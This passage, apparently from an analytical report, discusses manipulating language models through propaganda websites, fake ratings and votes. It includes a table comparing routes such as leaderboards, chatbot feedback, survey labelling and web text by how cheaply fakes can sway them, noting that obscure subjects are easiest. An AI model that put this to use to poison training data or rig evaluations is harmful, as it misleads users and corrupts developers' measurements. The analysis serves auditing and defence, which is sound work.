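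The same difficulty affects any audit of propaganda sites that try to influence language models. An auditor who finds a site's claims in a chatbot's answers would need to ask again with web search switched off, and preferably compare the answers with those of a model trained before the site existed. The propagandist also has an unusually large share of the relevant text when few honest authors have written about a question. A high rate of false answers to such questions may therefore be a poor guide to how the chatbot answers common ones.

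### The routes compared

| Route | Does an account equal a vote? | Can fakes reach half of a slice? | Has it happened outside a test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender systems | Usually, for any one item | Yes, cheaply for items with few ratings | Yes for fake engagement; its effect on recommendations is unclear |
| Model leaderboards | No, an account can vote repeatedly | Rarely necessary, since a few percent can change a close ranking | Chatbot Arena knew of no attempts in January 2025 |
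| Chatbot feedback | No, an account can submit many ratings | Yes, on subjects that nobody else rates | Unknown; the experiments used small open models |
| Paid surveys and labelling | Yes, within one survey | Possibly; 41% of respondents failed AI tests on the worst platform, but they were not necessarily fake accounts | Probably for automated answers; coordinated manipulation is unproven |
| Web text | No, developers count documents | Yes, on obscure subjects | Fabricated polls reached chatbots' answers in 2026; an effect on training is unproven |
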